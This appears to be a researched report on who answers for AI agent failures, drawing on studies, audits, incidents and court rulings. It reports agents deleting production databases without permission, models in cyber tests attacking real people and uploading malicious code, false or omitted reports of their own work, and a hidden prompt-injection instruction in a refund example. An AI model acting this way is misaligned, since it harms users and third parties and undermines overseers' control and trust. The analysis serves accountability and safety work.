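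The Australian government has gone further by accepting all 18 recommendations from a separate review of cyber risks from AI, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no new duty. One proposal is for officials to consider changing the criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Such an offence would suit cases involving AI agents, because a prosecutor could ask whether the company took precautions without having to find a person who intended the harm.

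### Matthias's responsibility gap

All of these schemes assume that it can be fair to make somebody answer for an agent. Matthias questioned this in 2004, when he described the responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible if the operator understood the machine and could control it, or the manufacturer if the design was faulty. Matthias argued that learning machines fit neither case. The manufacturer doesn't set all the rules the machine will follow, because the machine changes them through experience, and the operator cannot predict what it has learned. He argued that it is unfair to blame anybody for an action that nobody had enough control over, so society has to give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

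The argument needs some adjustment for the refund agent, because the model inside it normally changes only when the provider updates it. Still, nobody wrote the rule that produced the $150 refund, and nobody could have predicted that refund. But the shop has a good deal of control over its refunds as a whole. It can estimate from tests that 1% will be wrong, decide whether that is acceptable, and cap the size of each refund. Matthias is right about control over a single action, and this weakens the case for blaming somebody for that action, but it doesn't show that the shop lacked control over the risk.

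This view is the basis for tying responsibility to the choice to deploy. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that responsibility gaps are not inevitable, since people decide whether to use machines that nobody is responsible for. Employers already pay for many wrongs that their staff commit at work, even when the employers themselves did nothing wrong. Also in 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficient rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, as a condition of holding the post. The owner's row in the refund table assigns responsibility in the same way.

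Consent to the role can be less free than Champagne and Tonkens suggest. A head of customer service may accept it because refusing would end their career, and may have had no say in buying the agent. The proposal is more convincing for a proprietor or a director, who can decide not to use the agent. An organisation that follows it should place final responsibility at that level and give the owner of the agent narrower duties.

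A different reply assigns responsibility to whoever benefits from the agent. If the agent saves the shop $15,000 a month in staff time and its errors cost customers $2,000, the shop can compensate them and still keep most of the savings. Leaving the loss with customers would make them pay for the shop's savings. However, several parties usually benefit, since the provider earns fees and customers get faster refunds. Benefit is therefore a good argument for compensating the person who was harmed but a poor guide to dividing the cost between shop and provider.

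Compulsory insurance would avoid some of these disputes, as it does with cars. Suppose 1,000 shops each face a one-in-1,000 chance every year of an agent failure that costs $500,000. An insurer would expect one annual claim and could cover it by charging each shop $500 a year plus a share of its own costs. Injured customers would be paid even if nobody could establish the cause, and careful shops might get a discount.

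That calculation assumes that the shops' failures are mostly independent. If all 1,000 shops rent the same model, one bad update could affect them all at once and lead to $500 million in claims. Insurers also pay without requiring anyone to explain what happened, so a payment can satisfy an injured customer while leaving the shop with the same faulty agent.

The replies work well for deciding who should explain, repair and pay, but less well for assigning moral blame. If the shop tested its agent, capped its refunds and gave the manager time to review them, one wrong refund may be nobody's fault morally, as with some accidents. The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 that people still want to punish someone when a machine causes serious harm, and may pick an undeserving target. Deciding the roles beforehand can reduce that danger if the shop treats a duty to answer as separate from guilt,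 but otherwise the table becomes a list of people to blame.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

People can also assign roles to the agents themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how a team of agents behaves. Earlier research had found that a team sometimes acts less safely than a single agent built on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others.

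In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Catching 27 cases, the minimum for the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the agents' program caught.

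One agent did the whole job in the comparison condition. In the team condition, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. All agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

Teams scored lower, but the gap varied widely by model. It was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five models), 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from a team's results on another task.

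Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the team. Reviewing each coder's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or telling coders to report concerns to the project manager.

A safety lead worked better. The project manager gave one coder responsibility for the safety of the finished program and authority to change any file. The most reliable arrangement also had a document, written before the work was divided, stating the safety requirements for the whole system.

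To see why, the researchers used another AI model to read the transcripts. It noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team these behaviours could explain:

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
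|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The lead seems to help mainly because somebody checks the whole program and acts on the result. The document seems to help by making each agent more cautious in its own part. The gain from group chat was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

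The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. The researchers assigned the arrangements but not the testing and fixing, so something else about the successful runs could have caused both the checks and the better scores. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its judgements with quotations. On the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The combined arrangement still brought most models close to the single agent's score there, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points below it.

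In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent. For most of the newer models, the gap between team and single-agent scores was small to begin with. All five models came from Anthropic, so the results may not apply to other companies' agents.

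Making every agent responsible was much less effective than giving one agent both the duty and the power to act. If the shop uses separate agents to read messages, assess damage and issue refunds, one of them should check the refund as a whole before payment. That agent still needs a human owner, like any other.

### Why this is not evidence about human teams

Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

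The agents' behaviour looks similar to that of bystanders but may have a different cause. A bystander may fear embarrassment, assume somebody has already called for help, or expect to share the blame. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent assigned one part of a program may simply stay within that part. The researchers offer this explanation and add that staying within assigned limits is often sensible, since an agent that ignores them can also be dangerous.

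The teams also differed from human ones in ways that could change the result. Every member was a copy of the same model, with no reputation to protect and no past dealings with the others. Eight human programmers would probably have talked to each other, and some would have worried about being sued if a patient died. The agent that became safety lead got its authority immediately and could rewrite a colleague's work without an argument. A company that gives an employee the same title may not give them the time or power to do the job, and colleagues may check less because they assume the lead will.

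None of the experiments included people, so they cannot show how a team of people and AI agents behaves. If the shop made its manager the safety lead over several refund agents, the manager might catch mistakes that no single agent is responsible for. But the help desk might stop looking for those mistakes. Only a test with real staff could show which effect was larger.

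## Whether a record can explain a run that cannot be repeated

If the shop's agent refunds $150 instead of the correct $100, the agent's owner has to explain the mistake. The owner has an audit trail, but running the same order again may well produce a $100 refund. People disagree about whether the trail alone is then enough to explain the mistake.

One side holds, as in debugging and experimental science, that nobody has explained a failure until they can reproduce it or prevent it by changing its supposed cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) hold a version of this view in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Before accepting that an earlier event caused an agent's action, they want someone to restore the agent to a saved state, change the event and let the agent continue, or else to use a method that such tests have validated. Finance has relied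 on repeatability too. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that existing oversight assumes a validated model will do the same thing on the same inputs until someone changes it.

Others hold that a faithful record of actions is enough. Nian and colleagues want an auditor to be able to decide from the record alone whether an action complied with policy and who was responsible. Neely says that when a deal is disputed, people first ask who authorised it, within what limits, and what happened.

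These positions conflict less than they seem to. If the shop wants to know whether a manager approved a refund, it can check the record, and re-running the agent would add nothing. But if the shop suspects that the agent overpaid because the help desk's note was vague, it needs to know what the agent would have done with a clearer note, which the log of one run can't show. The remaining disagreement is over how often an investigation depends on a claim about causes.

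### Three kinds of replay

People use "replay" for three procedures that prove different things.

| Replay | What the shop does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back | Displays the stored messages, tool calls and results | What the record contains, and whether it is intact |
| Exact recomputation | Runs the agent again from a saved state and compares every output | Whether the saved state was enough to reproduce the run |
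| Repeated re-running | Runs the case many times and counts the failures | Roughly how often the agent fails on this case |

Reading back a record doesn't rerun any of the work, so it can show which photographs the manager saw, but not whether the agent would have paid $100 if it had seen a clearer one. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested only this kind of replay when they reproduced the hashes of past cases. They also describe two intermediate forms, which rerun the workflow but use recorded responses for some or all of the outside services.

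A company that runs its own model with deterministic serving can recompute the model's outputs exactly, but a run can also vary for reasons outside the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this using a fixed program instead of a model. The program continued from 24 saved states in a test environment where tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

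An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. Comparing final scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the scores never differed. Even a perfect match is a limited explanation. If the shop recomputes the $150 refund exactly, it knows that it recorded everything needed to reproduce the payment, but not which of the recorded details led to the refund.

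Most shops rent a model and can't reproduce its output exactly, so they have to re-run the case several times. They first have to decide what to keep the same. If the agent looks up the order in the live system, it may find that the shop has already refunded the customer. The shop could supply the recorded responses from the first run instead, but the agent may make a new request that has no recorded response.

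The shop also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The agent reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, every run ended with a decision to quarantine a faulty record, but only the first also called the tool for alerting a person, a difference that someone comparing only the decisions would have missed.

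### Estimating the failure rate after an incident

Suppose the shop runs the disputed order 20 times on a copy of its systems where no money moves, and the agent overpays three times. The estimated failure rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. Twenty runs are too few to be precise about it. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

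Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval is about 5% to 36%.

If the agent never overpays in the 20 re-runs, the shop still can't conclude that overpayments are rare. An agent with a true failure rate of 14% would complete 20 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The shop can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%. It would need about 300 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

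The shop chose this order because the agent had got it wrong, so it should leave the original overpayment out of the count. For the same reason, the result applies to orders like this one and probably overstates the agent's error rate on refunds in general.

Once the shop has a rate, it can ask why an agent with that failure rate was in service. That question is more useful than why the agent paid $150 on one particular afternoon, for which the best available answer might be that the agent overpays on such orders about one time in seven, and this was one of those times. The owner can say whether they tested orders of this kind before launch, and whether they accepted the error rate or didn't know about it. If the shop gets 200 such orders a month, it should expect about 30 overpayments, although the interval allows for anything from 10 to 72. At $50 each, 30 overpayments would cost $1,500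 a month, which the owner can be asked to justify.

A low rate is harder to interpret. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 re-runs, the decision to deploy it looks reasonable, and the overpayment may have been bad luck. But the re-runs may also have left out whatever caused the overpayment, such as a note from another agent that somebody has since deleted. Only a record of what the agent read that day could help the shop tell which happened.

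### Replaying an incident under changed conditions

Re-running a case is more informative when investigators change something. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. It was testing models' hacking skills when some of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent).

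The transcript seemed to explain the attack, because the model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the run up to just before the attack, added facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. If the model had attacked only because it lacked those facts, adding them should have stopped it. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

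They also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The lower rates for newer Claude models may not mean that they are safer, because those models more often suspected an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Replays of this kind therefore have a weakness that replays of ordinary software do not, because a model may detect the replay and act differently as a result.

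The investigation strongly supports Pakhomov and Nijkamp's position. AISI had a detailed transcript, including the model's reasoning, but testing did not support the obvious reading of it. However, the researchers could build the replay only because they had that transcript. They also didn't need a rerun to establish some of the facts that matter most for responsibility. As Anthropic notes, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for the test, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

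### Finding the step that caused a failure

When investigators look for the step to repair in a failed run, the step that did the damage is often the wrong one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a refund agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to pay in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The payment call did the damage, but it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier.

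Shah's method keeps every action before a chosen step unchanged, reruns the agent from that step many times, and counts the bad outcomes. Suppose the agent issues the wrong refund in 40% of runs restarted from the lookup, 45% of those restarted from the decision, and 100% of those restarted from the payment call. The method identifies the decision as the cause because it is the last step from which a rerun could still have prevented the wrong refund.

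Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. If the agent overpays only when the note is vague and the agent also misreads a photograph, correcting either mistake prevents the overpayment, so testing them one at a time would make each look fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be added. In a test case with two equally necessary mistakes, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

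Most automated tools give the log to a language model and ask it to find the faulty step, without re-running anything. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test for this, Who&When, which uses failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best result for identifying the exact step was only 14.2%.

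Models have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark in October. On short logs, averaging nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best, finding the faulty step 52.4% of the time. On long logs, averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 39.3%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 long logs, so 39.3% would be 11 correct answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. Specialised methods might do better than the simple prompts used in this comparison.

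Part of the difficulty may be that models' answers leave out information present in their internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model as it processed short logs. The classifier found the faulty step 47.6% of the time, while none of three ways of prompting the model got above 14.3%.

People find this hard too. The three experts who marked the original Who&When logs spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The answers used to score the models therefore depend partly on judgement.

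Agreement can be better when the task is narrower. In *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, two people independently marked the decisive error and reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When the researchers corrected that step in 30 sampled runs and let the agent continue, all 30 succeeded. This is good evidence that the people had found steps that mattered, though some runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. Models agree less reliably. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading models each named the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. They were unanimous on 766 and split two to one on 346, and people had to review the other 384.

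Better records make it much easier to find the step that caused a failure. In tests on planted faults, Shah and Kathrotia could find that step for nearly every failure with a fuller record, but rarely with ordinary logs. When they removed the fields showing where each piece of text had come from, they found the step in only 48.3% of runs. Information missing from the logs may therefore explain some of the poor results on Who&When.

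Counting causes across many logs can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at 9,199 successful attacks on agents in a safety benchmark and found that 84.9% had arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the benchmark's tasks delivered the attack that way, so the finding doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. The shop could make the same mistake if it noticed that most bad refunds involved lamps but didn't check what share of its orders were for lamps.

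### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' text is left. One agent may have written an assessment, another edited it, and somebody pasted the result into an email without recording who wrote what. Nian and colleagues tested a method that can recover some of this missing information about authorship. While each agent writes, software slightly shifts the probabilities of its words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with access to the register of keys can later check which agent's pattern fits each passage.

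In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it marked overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%, and it recovered the order of the agents' contributions with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1. When a test removed all agent identifiers, only 21.5% to 24.5% of its attributions at the level of whole agents were correct, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. That accuracy may give an investigator a lead, but it is far too low to assign blame.

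The method also works only if someone switched it on before the agents wrote the text. It can suggest which agent wrote "refund the full $150", but it can't show whether a manager approved the payment or the payment followed the shop's rules. Nian and colleagues present it as a fallback for when logging has failed.

### The agent's own account

The shop could also ask the agent why it paid $150, but the agent would have no memory of the run. The same caution applies to the "confession" an agent wrote after an incident at PocketOS, a software company. The reasoning a model writes during a run is better evidence because it comes before the action and may have influenced it, but it can leave out what mattered.

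Researchers at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and answering an exam question is very different from handling a refund, but the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can omit the deciding factor.

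Järviniemi and colleagues found related problems in much newer models. When models continued the attack, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Models also gave bad reasons. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers counted supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

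Asking the models directly would have misled investigators in another way. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued the attack under conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. An investigator who relied on those answers would have expected the models to stop.

An agent's report can also be accurate but incomplete. OpenAI found in November 2026 that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles in two tests. If the shop's agent could not open the customer's photographs and refunded the full price anyway, it might report only that it had issued the refund. The harness's log would show the failed attempt to open the photographs.

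Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents much as an auditor would. Confirmation from an exchange or broker ranks first, internal logs and re-runs rank lower, and the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence rank last. In their invented example, the agent reports holding 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

Low-ranking evidence can still be useful. The model had written that the people it targeted were simulated, so AISI's researchers knew to test whether it was acting on a mistaken view of them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the model's written reasoning, although they could not verify it. The shop can likewise treat its agent's explanation as a suggestion to check against the log and then test by re-running the order.

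### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

Researchers could compare the two positions by collecting several hundred failed runs, each with a full audit trail and a saved state from partway through. They would have planted the cause in half of the runs, such as a missing instruction or a misleading note. One group of investigators would get only the audit trails, while another could also restart the agent from the saved states after changing one thing.

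Both groups would have to say which action broke a rule, who had approved it, what caused it and what change would prevent it. Before that, the researchers would restore each state without changing anything and check that the agent behaved as it had originally. Its outputs should be identical if the system allows exact recomputation, and its failure rates should be similar if it doesn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of this kind for any of the methods they reviewed. They have proposed their own experiment for rented models but have not run it.

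Scoring is easy where the researchers planted the cause of the failure. For the other failures, they could make the change that each group recommends and see whether the agent fails less often. This would take far more than 20 runs. They would need about 140 runs before the change and 140 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 15% to 5%.

If the investigators with only the audit trails identified causes and remedies as well as those who could re-run the work, most organisations could do without re-running. If they did as well at identifying rule-breaking and approvals but worse at identifying causes, a record would be enough to decide who must answer for a failure but not to prevent the next one. The AISI investigation and the modest scores on Who&When suggest the second result is more likely. For short tasks, the computing for 280 runs would cost $2.80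 to $14 at the one to five cents a run that Mehta reported, so most of the budget would go on the investigators' time.

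## Who has answered for agent failures in practice

Nobody has run that experiment, but agents have failed in public. People have then had to argue over who should explain the failure, repair the damage and pay for it, often without a complete record of what happened.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a practice copy of its systems. The founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent encountered a login that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It used a credential it had found in an unrelated file to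 send one request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this and offered no credential with narrower access. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a credential to one project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

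When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This "confession" does not prove that the agent ignored its safety rules, as Crane claims. The agent wrote it afterwards, and the rule it quoted at greatest length forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion was not a git command, so the agent admitted breaking a rule that, as worded, did not cover the deletion. Its statement that it never checked the volume is more useful, because an investigator could compare it with a log of the agent's commands.

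Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work, and blames Railway even more. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility and contacted lawyers. The Daily WTF, a site about software mistakes, blames PocketOS instead. It argues that Cursor asks for approval before an agent acts through an outside company's MCP connection, and that teams like this one turn that protection off. But the agent sent its request as an ordinary command, not through Railway's MCP connection, so the criticism holds only if PocketOS had also let the agent run commands without approval. Crane does not say whether it had.

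On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the restoration itself took about an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Railway then added the 48-hour delay to the older interface. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation, so PocketOS and its customers apparently bore the cost.

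### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune, relying on Lemkin's posts, reported that he had declared a code freeze but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and admitted acting without permission. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. Lemkin recovered the data himself. Anyone who took the agent's apology as a sign of honesty might also have believed its claim about recovery, which Lemkin later said he should have challenged.

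The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing separated the agent's development work from the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit therefore answered for the failure as the provider, while Lemkin suffered the lost time and worry.

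### Amazon and its Kiro agent

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. GeekWire, a technology news site, summarised the report and Amazon's rebuttal. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

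Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a role configured with the wrong permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

These accounts are compatible, since somebody may have given Kiro more access than intended and Kiro may then have used it to make a drastic change. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and it does not explain who set up the role or who let the agent work without review. Those details would show whether the "user" was an engineer who made a mistake or a team following normal practice. Management may share responsibility, since Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports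 that management had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Blaming only the engineers could make them a moral crumple zone.

Neither account comes from a neutral party, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that both a limit and an approval had been missing.

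A later dispute over outages on Amazon's shopping site raised the same question. Amazon said that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread. "User error" describes only the engineer's part, although the tool, whoever maintained the wiki and whoever designed those systems also contributed.

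### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic first blamed a group of failures mainly on a faulty test set-up, and later gave its own models more of the blame. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic also ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and none of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

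The July report described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

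In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points, so its stopping may have been luck.

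More of the responsibility fell on Anthropic after the September assessment, because a model's tendency to explain away evidence is the developer's problem, while a wrong setting in a partner's test is largely the partner's. Anthropic accepts that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and says Claude should also behave properly when other protections fail.

The organisations that the models attacked suffered the harm, and Anthropic says it notified them. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate with access to its staff and transcripts. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) examined these attacks and similar incidents at OpenAI, and found that the law had no clear answer on who was liable.

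A fourth incident, a break-in, happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had not included these, so the record of the break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

The clearest rulings so far concern chatbots that gave customers wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already flown. The answer linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

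In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal mostly upheld a customer's small claim over inaccurate information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for that information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

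Much of the case depended on records. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced the relevant part, so the tribunal found that the airline had not proved that defence.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in 2026. A chatbot on a cosmetic treatment company's website had wrongly described its two doctors as specialists. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court held the doctors, who ran the company, responsible and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing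 that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, foreseeability and how far others were at fault.

Courts have ruled less often on agents that act, and those rulings are less settled. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. A district court barred the assistant in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban in August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers under two anti-hacking laws. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that this was a preliminary ruling on particular facts. The assistant's instructions passed through the user's computer, and the result might differ for an agent that was more autonomous or that contacted Amazon directly. Amazon can still pursue other claims, such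 as breach of its terms.

In another American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a court allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against the supplier of a screening tool. The theory, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, was that the supplier acted as an agent of the employers who used the tool. A supplier may therefore face claims from people with whom it has no contract. None of these rulings decides who pays when an AI agent deletes a customer's data or refunds the wrong amount.

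### The November 2026 outages

In mid-November 2026, several large systems failed within days of each other, and people blamed AI before anyone had established the causes. Microsoft's office services went down on November 12. The next day, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and several large banks had outages the following Monday. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's explanation: "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence.

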